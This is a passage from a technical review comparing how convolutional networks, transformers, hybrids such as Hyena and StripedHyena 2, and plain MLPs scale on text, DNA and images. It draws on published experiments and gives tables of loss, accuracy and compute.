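| | GLUE | 57.8 | 61.4 | 62.4 | – |

Going from Large to XL nearly doubled the lightweight convolution's compute per input, but its loss barely changed and its GLUE score fell by 3.5 points. Its SuperGLUE and SQuAD scores also fell. The transformer improved on every measure over the same step.

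These results also give a rough compute-equivalent gain. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the ratio of their compute per input is roughly the ratio of their training compute. Interpolation between the transformer's results suggests that the lightweight convolution needed about 1.3 times as much compute as a transformer with the same loss at the Small size, 2 times at Base, 4 at Large and 7 at XL. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the gap between LSTMs and transformers also grows with scale.

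The Performer started far behind the transformer and improved little with size. From Base to Large, its loss fell by 2.7 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent for the transformer. The Mixer's loss, by contrast, stayed between 0.12 and 0.15 above the transformer's at all four sizes, but its GLUE score got worse.

### The fitted slopes

Tay and colleagues fitted a straight line to each architecture's results against compute and compared the slopes.

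| Architecture | Slope of pretraining performance | Slope of task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| GLU-Transformer (gated feed-forward layers) | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Evolved Transformer (found by automated search) | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Lightweight convolution | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Performer | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| ALBERT (the same weights in every layer) | 0.08 | −0.12 |

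The standard transformer has the steepest slope in both columns, but the GLU-Transformer had a lower loss at every size up to Large and the same loss at XL.

These slopes are not scaling exponents, because the fit subtracts no irreducible loss and uses a straight line for results that visibly curve. A straight line can also overstate how well an architecture scales if it starts badly and makes its largest gains early, as the Performer did.

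The slopes are also hard to reproduce, so the individual results are better evidence. A line fitted to the transformer's five main results, with compute on a logarithmic axis, has the reported slope of 0.54. But the same calculation gives 0.40 for the lightweight convolution, not the reported 0.32, and 0.49 for the Performer, not the reported 0.25. The published fits may include further runs or treat the data differently. At least one figure looks like a mistake. The Mixer's task performance has a slope of 0.65 against parameters, the highest of any architecture, but −0.03 against compute, although its parameters and compute rise together.

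### Changing ranks and misleading losses

The first of Tay and colleagues' two general conclusions is that the best architecture at one scale may not be the best at another. With under 20 million parameters, the Evolved Transformer was slightly better than the standard transformer on both loss and GLUE score. At the XL size it was worse on both, with a loss of 1.55 against 1.49, though it also had fewer parameters. The lightweight convolution had a lower loss than the Mixer at the Small size and a higher one from Base upwards.

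This undermines the advice of Hestness and colleagues to test new architectures on small data sets. That advice may work for variants of one recurrent design, but comparing only the smallest models here would have suggested that the lightweight convolution and the transformer perform about equally. The convolution's loss was only 0.03 higher at the smallest size, but 0.26 higher at XL.

The second conclusion is that models with the same pretraining loss can perform very differently on later tasks. Three models in the experiment had a loss of 1.61. On GLUE, the Large transformer scored 86.4, the XL Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the encoder, scored 79.8, and the XL Mixer scored 57.3. The XL lightweight convolution had the same loss as the Base transformer but scored ten points lower.

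The training task helps explain this. A model can often fill in a few missing words from the words next to the gap, which a convolution handles well. The later tests depend much more on links between distant parts of the input.

### Comparing two texts

A year earlier, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?*, had found the kind of task on which convolutions fail. They compared a transformer with lightweight, dynamic and dilated convolutions (dilated filters have gaps), all with about 230 million parameters. On tasks with a single text, such as detecting abusive comments or sorting news by topic, the best convolution beat the transformer in six of seven cases. The exception was film reviews, where the transformer led by 94.2 to 93.9 per cent.

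Many of these margins mean little. The best convolution classified 94.2 per cent of questions correctly and the transformer 93.6 per cent, a difference of three questions out of 500, and that convolution was the best of three kinds compared with one transformer. But the results clearly show no general failure of convolutions on language at this size, and pretraining helped them about as much as it helped the transformer.

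On tasks with two texts, however, the convolutions scored well below the transformer. In MultiNLI, a model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The convolutions reached about 75 per cent accuracy and the transformer about 84. On SQuAD, the convolutions scored about 70 and the transformer about 90.

On SQuAD, the convolutional encoder reads the question and passage as one long sequence. A filter seven tokens wide reaches three tokens to either side, so twelve layers carry information at most 36 tokens in each direction. A question at the start of the sequence therefore can't affect how the encoder processes an answer 100 tokens later.

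Besides the difficulty with distance, a lightweight filter gives the token three places back the same weight whatever that token is. Comparing two sentences requires matching words in one with corresponding words in the other, which may be at any position. Self-attention does this directly because it sets its weights by comparing the content of the two positions. The decoder in these convolutional models kept its attention to the encoder's output, so it had access to both texts, but only after the encoder had processed them largely in isolation.

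Tay and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the encoder a single layer of attention between the two texts. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose from about 75 to about 83 per cent, within about a point of the transformer. This is strong evidence that the convolutions lacked one specific ability and were otherwise sound. The missing ability also accounts for much of their deficit in the 2022 experiment, because most GLUE tasks present pairs of sentences. It does not explain why the lightweight convolution's scores dropped from Large to XL, since both models lacked it.

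### How far the 2022 results can be trusted

Tay and colleagues trained every architecture with the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule. These settings came from T5 and reflected years of work on transformers, so the comparison is uniform but favours transformers. In their report on the 2021 experiments, they had already written that tuning would probably improve the convolutions.

Every model was also trained for the same number of steps. Each step used 65,536 tokens in the 2021 experiments. If the 2022 runs did the same, every model trained on about 34 billion tokens, which is more than 2,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest transformer and about 12 for the XL one. The results therefore show what happens when the model grows but the data do not, rather than how performance scales under compute-optimal training. Any architecture eventually levels off when only the model grows,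 but the XL transformer still gained from its extra size, so the lightweight convolution at least reached its limit sooner.

The way the XL models were enlarged from the Large ones may have hurt the convolutions in particular. The standard Large and XL sizes both have 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers, with vectors of 1,024 numbers. XL has feed-forward layers four times as wide and attention heads with four times as many values in total, but a convolution has no attention heads to enlarge. If the lightweight convolution model followed the standard sizes, as its parameter count suggests, its XL version had larger feed-forward layers but convolutions of the same size as in Large.

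Each result also comes from a single run, and a single run can go badly. The XL Switch Transformer, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks, had over seven times the parameters of the Large version but a higher loss (1.62 against 1.56). Tay and colleagues blamed poor scaling choices and said to take that result "with a pinch of salt". The flat step in the lightweight convolution's loss could have a similar cause.

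The Mixer model's decoder used transformer layers instead of Mixer layers, which may account for much of its good loss. The results therefore don't show how a language model built entirely from Mixer layers would scale.

These problems weaken the evidence for a plateau more than the evidence that convolutions fall behind. The plateau depends on one XL model, whereas the widening gap in loss was already visible at Base and Large. Dynamic convolutions showed the same widening gap. Their loss matched the transformer's at the smallest size but was 0.21 higher at Large, even though they used more than twice the compute.

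### Hyena and long convolutions

The filters in these experiments were short and, except in the dynamic version, ignored the content of the text. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, changed both properties. Their Hyena layer has filters as long as the whole input. Storing a separate weight for every distance would take too many parameters, so a small neural network computes the weight from the distance. The layer then alternates convolution with gating, in which it multiplies the result by values computed from the input itself:

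z₁ = v  and  zₙ₊₁ = xₙ ⊙ (hₙ ∗ zₙ)

Here *v* and each *x* are projections of the input, *h* is a long filter and ∗ means convolution. The filter can bring information from any distance, and the gate lets the content of the text determine what passes. With a fast Fourier transform, computation grows as *n* log *n* with the number of positions *n*, compared with *n*² for attention.

Hyena uses no attention. Poli and colleagues compared it with a GPT-style transformer on The Pile, a large collection of text. With 355 million parameters and 15 billion training tokens, Hyena reached a perplexity of 9.2, compared with 9.1 for the transformer, and used about 18 per cent fewer FLOP. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. On the SuperGLUE benchmark, a Hyena model did about as well as a transformer of similar size when the prompt included three examples (averaging 49.3 versus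 49.1), but worse without examples (41.5 versus 43.8).

The whole saving comes from skipping the attention calculation, so its size depends on how long the texts are relative to the width of the model. It reduces compute per token but is not evidence of a better scaling exponent. Using fewer FLOP also did not always save time. Hyena used the hardware less efficiently than FlashAttention, so it ran faster only on sequences somewhere beyond 4,000 tokens.

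Poli and colleagues call their scaling curve "preliminary", and it ends well short of the size at which the lightweight convolution stalled. But they showed that a convolutional network without attention can match a transformer's loss on text at several hundred million parameters, a size at which the older convolutions already did worse than transformers.

### StripedHyena 2 and DNA

Hyena's larger successors bring back some attention layers. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes StripedHyena 2, which combines gated convolutions of three lengths. In their tests, the short filters span 7 positions, the medium ones 128 and the long ones the entire sequence. Five of the 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter version are attention layers.

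Its main use is in Evo 2, a model that predicts DNA one letter at a time. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes one version with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion letters, and another with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion. These are among the largest training runs of any mostly convolutional network.

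Ku and colleagues compared several 7-billion-parameter designs after training each on 400 billion letters. A model with only attention layers reached a perplexity of 3.09, and the mixture of all three convolution lengths reached 2.83. Random guessing among four letters gives a perplexity of 4, so the mixture's improvement over guessing, measured in loss, was about a third larger than the attention-only model's. Replacing two out of every three long convolutions with short ones raised the perplexity only from 2.87 to 2.88. At 40 billion parameters, StripedHyena 2 also trained 1.2 to 2.9 times faster than an optimized transformer, with the largest gains on long sequences.

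Other experiments on DNA suggest that architectures differ in how quickly loss improves with scale, which a comparison at one size can't show. Arc Institute's *Evo* describes a scaling study for the first Evo model, covering over 300 models with 6 million to 1 billion parameters. Transformers scaled less well than the Hyena designs when each token was a single letter of DNA. Brixi and colleagues also report that loss improves faster with scale for StripedHyena 2 than for transformers.

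The ranking on DNA is the reverse of the one Tay and colleagues found on ordinary text. The convolutions in the DNA models are better designed, but the data also differ. A single DNA letter carries very little information, so a model has to combine many neighbouring letters before it has anything meaningful to look up. Ku and colleagues argue that gated convolutions are good at this and at filtering out noise, while attention is better at retrieving a specific item from far away. In ordinary language models, the tokenizer has already joined letters into words and word pieces, so convolutions have less combining to do. The success of Evo 2 is therefore weak evidence that the same design would overtake transformers on ordinary text.

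Evo 2 can learn from examples in its prompt, an ability usually associated with large language models. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a follow-up from a year after the model's release, cites experiments by Breslow and colleagues in which the model did this and outperformed Qwen3 language models of similar size. Evo 2 contains attention layers, so these results don't show that convolutions alone would be enough.

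### Short convolutions in LFM2

LFM2, a family of models for phones and laptops, is the clearest descendant of the short convolution in general language models. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes models in which most layers use a gated convolution only three tokens wide. The rest use a form of attention that saves memory by sharing keys and values within groups of heads.

| LFM2 model | Layers | Attention layers | Convolution layers | Reach of the convolutions |
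|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million to 1.2 billion parameters | 16 | 6 | 10 | 20 tokens |
| 2.6 billion | 30 | 8 | 22 | 44 tokens |
| 8.3 billion (1.5 billion active per token) | 24 | 6 | 18 | 36 tokens |

The last column is calculated from the filter size. Each filter looks back two tokens, so ten convolution layers reach back twenty. Information from further back has to pass through an attention layer. LFM2 is therefore consistent with the earlier failures of convolutions on pairs of texts, because a single attention layer had already made up most of the deficit on MultiNLI.

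Liquid AI found this design through an automated search. The candidates included attention, convolutions, and Mamba and other linear recurrent layers. The search trained each candidate, scored it on more than 50 internal tests, and measured its speed and memory use on actual devices. It repeatedly selected short convolutions with a few attention layers. Adding linear recurrent layers did not improve overall quality under the same speed and memory limits.

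Liquid AI had used perplexity to measure quality in an earlier search, but found that perplexity did not reliably predict scores on actual tasks. Tay and colleagues had found the same problem three years earlier.

On a Samsung phone, the LFM2 model with 1.2 billion parameters processed a 4,000-token prompt at 222 tokens per second, compared with 130 for Llama-3.2-1B, a transformer of similar size. But the search selected for quality within a phone's limits rather than for the lowest loss with a given amount of training compute. The released models also trained on at least 10 trillion tokens, or more than 28,000 per parameter for the smallest, and learned partly by imitating another model's predictions. Their test scores show that a mostly convolutional language model can be competitive at a few billion parameters, but not how steeply its loss would fall under compute-optimal training.

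## Controlled experiments on images: convolutional networks against transformers

On text, convolutional networks fell further behind transformers as both grew larger. On images the gap is much smaller, and some experiments find none, though the first large comparison favoured transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT) and tested it against ResNets, the standard CNNs of the time. The ResNets did better with small training sets, but the transformers overtook them with large ones.

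### The crossover between 9 and 90 million images

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained each model on one of three collections of labelled images: ImageNet (1.3 million images), its superset ImageNet-21k (14 million) or JFT-300M, a private Google collection (303 million). They then fine-tuned each model on ImageNet. The table gives the transformers' accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. In a name such as ViT-L/16, "L" is the model size (Base, Large or Huge) and "16" is the patch width in pixels.

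| Model | Parameters | 1.3 million images | 14 million | 303 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 77.9 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 76.5 | 85.2 | 87.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | 632 million | – | 85.1 | 88.0 |

When pretrained on ImageNet alone, the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of comparable size, and the Large model did worse than the Base one. With the larger collections, they overtook the ResNets. BiT-L, a very large ResNet pretrained on JFT-300M, reached 87.5 per cent accuracy, while ViT-H/14 reached 88.6 per cent after fine-tuning at a higher resolution than the one used for the table. Going from 14 million to 303 million images added only 0.2 points for the Base model but 2.9 for the Huge one.

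After training on a random subset of 9 million images from JFT-300M, ViT-B/32 was much less accurate than a ResNet-50, which runs slightly slower. With 90 million or more images, ViT-B/32 was more accurate. A larger pair, ViT-L/16 and a double-width ResNet-152, showed the same reversal.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the reversal to the ViT having much less inductive bias than a CNN. Its position codes initially carry no information about which patches are neighbours, so it has to learn all spatial relations from the data, and with few images it overfits. After training, nearby patches had similar position codes, and some attention heads in the early layers attended only to nearby patches, much as a convolution does. Other heads in the same layers attended to most of the image, which an early convolutional layer cannot do.

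Hybrids that put a ResNet in front of the transformer fit this explanation, because the ResNet's built-in assumptions saved compute at smaller budgets but made no difference at larger ones. One hybrid reached 84.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with 106 exaFLOP of pretraining (an exaFLOP is 10^18 FLOP), while a pure transformer reached 84.4 per cent with 196 exaFLOP. At about 1,600 exaFLOP, a hybrid and a pure transformer both reached 87.1 per cent.

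Dosovitskiy and colleagues also write that ResNets "plateau sooner" than transformers as the training set gets larger. But each network in that experiment stayed the same size as the data grew, and any architecture levels off under those conditions.

### A constant multiple of compute

"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" also compares the architectures by training compute, which is a fairer test of scaling. It reports results for seven ResNets, six transformers and five hybrids of different sizes, all trained on JFT-300M. Averaged over five test sets, the transformers needed a quarter to a half of the ResNets' compute to reach the same accuracy. The table lists individual models to show whether that advantage grew with scale. The compute for a ResNet of equal accuracy is interpolated from the nearest ResNets.

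| Transformer | Compute (exaFLOP) | ImageNet accuracy | Compute for an equally accurate ResNet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 55 | 80.7 | about 98 | 1.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | 196 | 84.4 | about 450 | 2.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | 783 | 86.3 | about 1,800 | 2.3 |
| ViT-L/16, trained twice as long | 1,567 | 87.1 | about 3,100 | 2.0 |

The ratio stays near two while compute rises 28-fold. If it had grown as fast as the gap that Gundlach and colleagues found between LSTMs and transformers on text, it would have risen from 1.8 to more than 6. The estimate is rough because each model was pretrained only once, but convolutional networks and transformers appear to differ in the coefficient of their scaling laws, not the exponent.

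Even the factor of two depends on the test. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also scored the models against cleaned-up ImageNet labels, where a ResNet trained with 563 exaFLOP reached 89.7 per cent and a ViT trained with 783 exaFLOP reached 89.4. The same interpolation on these labels gives ratios between 0.6 and 1.4, so neither architecture had a consistent lead.

### ConvNeXt

The ResNet design dated from 2015, and the transformers came with newer training methods. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) tested how much of the difference would remain if CNNs had the same advantages. They changed a ResNet-50 step by step to resemble Swin, a transformer that computes attention within local windows and, like CNNs, lowers the resolution in deeper layers. They kept the compute per image roughly constant and never added attention. All the models in the table were trained on ImageNet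 alone.

| Stage | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.1 |
| Training recipe borrowed from transformers | 78.8 |
| Layers redistributed, image cut into patches at the input | 79.5 |
| A separate spatial filter for each feature, wider layers | 80.5 |
| Blocks rearranged, filters enlarged from 3×3 to 7×7 | 80.6 |
| Fewer activation functions and normalization layers | 81.4 |
| Different normalization, separate layers for lowering resolution | 82.0 |
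| Swin-T, for comparison | 81.3 |

The training recipe alone closed more than half of the gap to Swin-T. It lengthened training from 90 passes over the data to 300, used the AdamW optimizer and distorted the training images more heavily. The later changes were also already known, but nobody had combined them before. Liu and colleagues called the result ConvNeXt.

Training recipes mattered just as much for transformers. The Base ViT trained on ImageNet alone scored 77.9 per cent in 2020 and 81.8 per cent under a later recipe, even at a lower resolution. The 2020 crossover therefore depends on that year's training methods as well as the two architectures, and better methods could move it in either direction.

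Liu and colleagues then pretrained larger versions on the 14-million-image collection. ConvNeXt-L reached 87.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.3 for a Swin transformer of the same size and 86.8 for a ViT-L/16, which used nearly twice as much compute per image. The largest ConvNeXt, with 350 million parameters, reached 87.8.

Liu and colleagues also tested ConvNeXt blocks without the pyramid shape of a normal CNN, keeping the resolution constant through all layers as a ViT does. ConvNeXt and ViT then differed by at most 0.2 points at each of three sizes. However, that comparison used only ImageNet, and even 14 million images is near the lower end of the crossover range from 2020. A modern CNN could still have fallen behind on hundreds of millions of images.

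### NFNets on four billion images

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, tested that possibility with unmodified NFNets, a family of pure CNNs from 2021. They pretrained networks of increasing depth and width on JFT-4B, a dataset of about four billion labelled images, using from 400 to 110,000 core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. Training lasted between a quarter of a pass and eight passes over the data, and they tuned the learning rate separately for each length.

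The loss on held-out images followed a power law in compute, which appears as a straight line on logarithmic axes. Smith and colleagues plot the line but do not give its exponent. They did not subtract an irreducible loss, so the curve would have flattened if the loss had come close to its floor. The straight line is therefore good evidence against a plateau over this 275-fold range of compute. The best model size and the best number of passes over the training data grew with compute at about the same rate, much as Hoffmann and colleagues had found for parameters and data in language models.

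After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the largest network, NFNet-F7+, was about as accurate as transformers that other Google researchers had pretrained on JFT-3B, a slightly smaller collection. Smith and colleagues estimated how long those transformers would take on the newer chips.

| Model | TPU-v4 core hours | TPU-v3 core hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | 110,000 | about 250,000 | 90.3 |
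| ViT-g/14 | about 120,000 | 210,000 | 90.2 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | about 130,000 | 230,000 | 90.3 |
| ViT-G/14 | about 280,000 | over 500,000 | 90.45 |

Showing the network several altered copies of each image during fine-tuning further raised the NFNet's accuracy, to 90.4 per cent. The best NFNet trained without extra data had reached 86.8 per cent, so this CNN gained a great deal from large-scale pretraining.

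The ranking by cost depends on the chip. The NFNet was the cheapest of the four on TPU-v4, for which its developers had optimized it, but on TPU-v3 it would have cost more than two of the three transformers. (Smith and colleagues print the TPU-v3 figure as 250 hours, which must mean 250,000.)

### What a matched budget can show

The NFNet result refutes the claim that CNNs stop improving on web-scale data. It does not establish that CNNs and transformers have equal scaling exponents, because Smith and colleagues compared their networks with only a few finished transformers from other groups. They had no transformer loss curve on JFT-4B to compare with their own.

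Published figures for training compute also depend on choices other than architecture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported in 2020 that ViT-L/16 slightly exceeded the accuracy of BiT-L using 680 TPU core-days instead of 9,900, which suggests that it needed almost 15 times less compute. When they trained both architectures themselves, the difference was only two to four times. They had warned that the training schedule, the optimizer and other settings could affect such figures.

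Differences in setup may have favoured either side in the NFNet comparison. The NFNets had slightly more training images and ran on chips that suited them. The transformers had been refined several times, and SoViT's designers had optimized its proportions for its compute budget, whereas Smith and colleagues tuned little beyond the learning rate and the length of training for the NFNets.

ImageNet accuracy is also too close to its ceiling to separate good models. Going from ViT-g/14 to ViT-G/14 took about 2.3 times the compute and raised accuracy by a quarter of a point. At that rate, a difference of 0.2 points corresponds to roughly a factor of two in compute. A transformer advantage as large as the one in the 2020 experiments could therefore produce only a negligible-looking difference in accuracy.

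*Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) gives a clearer example of the ceiling. On the cleaned-up ImageNet labels, ViT-G/14 scored 90.8 per cent and the older BiT-L 90.5. On ObjectNet, a harder set of photographs, they scored 70.5 and 58.7. The models also differ in size and training data, so the 12-point gap on ObjectNet doesn't measure the transformer's advantage, but the ImageNet scores barely show any difference between them.

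Scaling exponents are hard to compare across architectures because they are hard to estimate and also vary with model size. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, pretrained ResNets, transformers and MLP-Mixers on JFT-300M and fitted the error against the number of images seen. For one ViT, exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted the early part of the curve almost equally well. Halving the error that more data can remove takes 18 times as many images at 0.24 and about 6 times as many at 0.40. The best fit was 0.24, but 0.40 predicted the later results better. In all three families the larger model had the better exponent, so a large transformer would appear to scale better than a small CNN even if architecture made no difference.

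### Larger transformers

Zhai and colleagues make the most detailed case for scaling ViTs. They trained models from 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion images, and described the best error rate at each level of compute *C* with this formula:

error = a·(C + d)^(−b) + c

The constant *c* is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. The constant *d* is needed because even a trivial model, such as one that always guesses the most common class, gets some images right. Between these limits, the error followed a power law over more than two orders of magnitude of compute. The largest models began to do worse than the power law predicts, which Zhai and colleagues attribute to a performance ceiling on ImageNet.

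Large vision transformers learn well from few labelled examples. With ten labelled images per class, ViT-G/14 reached 84.9 per cent on ImageNet, more than 5 points above the previous best ViT. Larger models also needed fewer images during pretraining to reach the same few-example accuracy. The smallest ViT had to process nearly 100 times as many as the Large one. The largest models still improved when the pretraining collection grew from one to three billion images.

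Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues at Google (2023) trained a ViT with 22 billion parameters; the largest previous dense ViT had 4 billion. They report in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that performance on downstream tasks kept improving with scale, often with only a linear classifier on top of the frozen network.

In these comparisons, ViTs keep improving at sizes that none of the CNNs reached. Neither group trained a matching series of CNNs, so the results do not show that a CNN of the same size would have done worse. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was no strong evidence that pretrained ViTs beat pretrained CNNs in a fair evaluation, and the results from the larger ViTs do not provide such evidence.

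Combining convolution and attention also worked well at this scale. The hybrid model in *CoAtNet* (2021) reached 90.88 per cent accuracy on ImageNet after pretraining on JFT-3B, slightly above ViT-G/14.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Meta's DINOv3 comes in ViT and ConvNeXt versions, but it is not a direct comparison at scale because the ConvNeXts learned from a ViT. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a ViT with 7 billion parameters by self-supervision, using images without labels. They then produced smaller ViTs and ConvNeXts by distillation, in which a smaller network learns to imitate a larger one. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images, the original model was trained on a collection of 1.689 billion images, and the distilled ConvNeXt-Large has 198 million parameters. The ConvNeXts show that a CNN can acquire what a large transformer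 has learned. Nobody trained a 7-billion-parameter ConvNeXt in the same way, so the release does not show how well one would have learned by itself.

*nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, using medical images. It pretrained a CNN and a ViT on the same 2.1 million three-dimensional CT, MRI and PET scans, after choosing the designs under matched compute budgets. The CNN did better on tasks that require exact locations. On segmentation, in which a model outlines organs or tumours, it beat every other system when results were averaged over 34 data sets. It was also the only pretrained model to beat nnU-Net, a strong system trained from scratch for each data set.

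The ViT did better at classifying whole scans, finding similar ones and writing reports. Its lead is least certain in classification, where CT-FM, an earlier convolutional model pretrained with a different method, had almost the same average score (0.749 against 0.748, where 0.5 is chance). Harsy and colleagues suggest that their own CNN was weaker at classification because it was pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of scans, which prepares CNNs poorly for judgements about the whole image.

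The division between local and global tasks does not always hold. With a frozen DINOv3 ViT, Siméoni and colleagues achieved leading results in detecting and outlining objects in ordinary photographs. But long training made the features of individual patches worse in ViTs with more than about 300 million parameters, so the team had to add a training phase that keeps the similarities between patches close to those of a teacher network.

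Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, independently support the explanation by inductive bias. They trained over 600 networks on subsets of two image collections, from one image per class to the full set, and measured how closely the networks' internal activity and errors matched those of primates. ResNets matched better when data were scarce, and the architectures converged as the data grew. ConvNeXt is a CNN, but it needed more data, as the ViTs did. This suggests that details of the design or the training recipe matter as much as the choice between convolution and attention. The same networks could rank differently on ordinary accuracy tests, since similarity to primates is a different measure.

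### Why large vision models are transformers

The largest general vision models are nonetheless ViTs. They include the models with 7 and 22 billion parameters, and *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) also trains a series of ViTs with 1 to 7 billion parameters on web images. The evidence that ViTs are more accurate at equal compute is weak, so practical reasons probably explain much of the choice of ViTs for large models.

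A ViT works almost like a language model. Dosovitskiy and colleagues changed the original transformer as little as possible so that they could use existing, efficient implementations from language processing. They also found that large ViTs used memory more efficiently than ResNets. Smith and colleagues, who defend CNNs, accept that ViTs may have a practical advantage in using similar components for several kinds of data.

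A ViT outputs a sequence of vectors, one per patch, so it is easy to connect to a language model. In the experiments on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, a small fully connected network converted these vectors to the input width of Llama-3 8B, which answered questions about the images. A CNN can also be connected to a language model, because its grid of features can be flattened into a sequence, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues did in their hybrids.

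Patches also suit self-supervised training, in which a network often has to fill in hidden parts of an image. Siméoni and colleagues credit the flexibility of the patch-based ViT for much of the interest in such methods. Harsy and colleagues successfully trained a CNN this way, so self-supervised training does not require a transformer.

CNNs remain more efficient at high resolution, where full self-attention requires a lot of computation. Swin avoids most of that computation by using local windows, but ConvNeXt-B still processed 12.5 per cent more images per second than Swin at a resolution of 384 by 384 pixels.

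## Fully connected networks: what scale buys and what it costs

CNNs and vision transformers performed similarly once both had enough images, so data can apparently make up for much of a missing inductive bias. A fully connected network is a harder test of that idea because it takes an image as one long list of numbers and would learn just as well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained fully connected networks (MLPs) with modern methods in *Scaling MLPs*. To their knowledge, nobody had published a result for a plain MLP on ImageNet before.

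### A plain MLP on 12 million images

Bachmann and colleagues shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers. In their largest networks, a first layer compresses these into a vector *z* of 1,024 numbers, which six or twelve blocks then update in turn:

z ← z + W_c · σ(W_e · LN(z))

LN brings the values to a standard range, W_e makes the vector four times as wide, σ is the non-linear function and W_c restores the original width. The feed-forward part of a transformer layer has much the same form, except that its vector describes a single position rather than the whole image.

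They pretrained the networks for 800 passes over ImageNet-21k, which had about 12 million images after cleaning. They augmented the data by randomly flipping and cropping images and blending pairs of them. The table gives accuracy in per cent after fine-tuning. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 tiny training images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively.

| Network | Pretraining | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
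|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 6 blocks | none | 75.4 | 50.4 | 31.7 |
| MLP, 6 blocks | without augmentation | 69.9 | 43.0 | 15.2 |
| MLP, 6 blocks | with augmentation | 91.5 | 76.4 | 38.7 |
| MLP, 12 blocks | with augmentation | 94.2 | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| The same, averaged over 100 crops per test image | with augmentation | 95.5 | 82.6 | 51.5 |
| ResNet-18 | none | 93.2 | 75.6 | 69.7 |

After pretraining on 12 million images without augmentation, the MLP did worse on CIFAR-10 than when it was trained on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images with augmentation. Random crops and flips train the network to recognize an object when it is shifted or mirrored. A CNN's architecture already helps it handle shifts, but not mirroring. With augmentation, the MLP's first-layer weights also became more local, responding to small regions of the image.

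The best figures depend on averaging the predictions for 100 random crops of each test image. This added 8 points on ImageNet but just over one on CIFAR-10, where the object is usually in the centre. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that MLPs have trouble locating the object. The MLP also narrowly beat ResNet-18 on CIFAR, but it had been pretrained on 12 million images, while ResNet-18 had no extra data.

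### More images, fewer parameters

To measure scaling, Bachmann and colleagues pretrained MLPs of 9 to 124 million parameters on subsets of the data, froze them and trained a linear classifier on their outputs. The lowest error at each level of compute followed a power law plus a constant, with exponents between 0.12 and 0.35 depending on the test set. On CIFAR-100 the exponent was 0.25, so halving the error above the constant takes 16 times the compute. Plain MLPs therefore scale in the weakest sense, which is that they improve predictably. Even a single-layer perceptron does that. In *Implicit Bias Produces Neural Scaling Laws in Learning Curves*, D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025) derive power laws for one and find the same forms in CNNs and vision transformers, though the exponents vary.

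The best way to divide the compute was unusual. With training fixed at 50 passes, the optimal number of parameters *P* and of images *N* grew with compute *C* as:

P ∝ C^0.35  and  N ∝ C^0.65

With ten times the compute, an MLP should have 2.2 times the parameters and train on 4.5 times as many images. For a transformer language model, Hoffmann and colleagues' rule gives about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much training data.

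Two further measurements on CIFAR-100 explain the difference. When only the number of parameters limited the MLP, its error fell with an exponent of about 1. When only the number of images did, the exponent was about 0.35. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula pq/(p+q) then predicts a compute exponent of 0.26, close to the 0.25 that Bachmann and colleagues measured directly. The MLP's size soon stops being the main limit, and the limit becomes the number of examples it needs to learn what is built into other architectures. At that rate, using a thousand times more compute would require about 90 times as many images, or roughly a billion labeled images.

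### The comparison at equal compute

An MLP uses each weight once per image, so it needs very little computation for its size. In Bachmann and colleagues' tests on 64-by-64 images, an MLP with 67 million parameters needed 67 million operations per image. A ResNet-152 with 60 million parameters needed 13 billion, and a ViT with 86 million needed 23 billion because it applied most of its weights at each of 256 patches. A comparison at equal parameter counts would therefore put the MLP at a large disadvantage.

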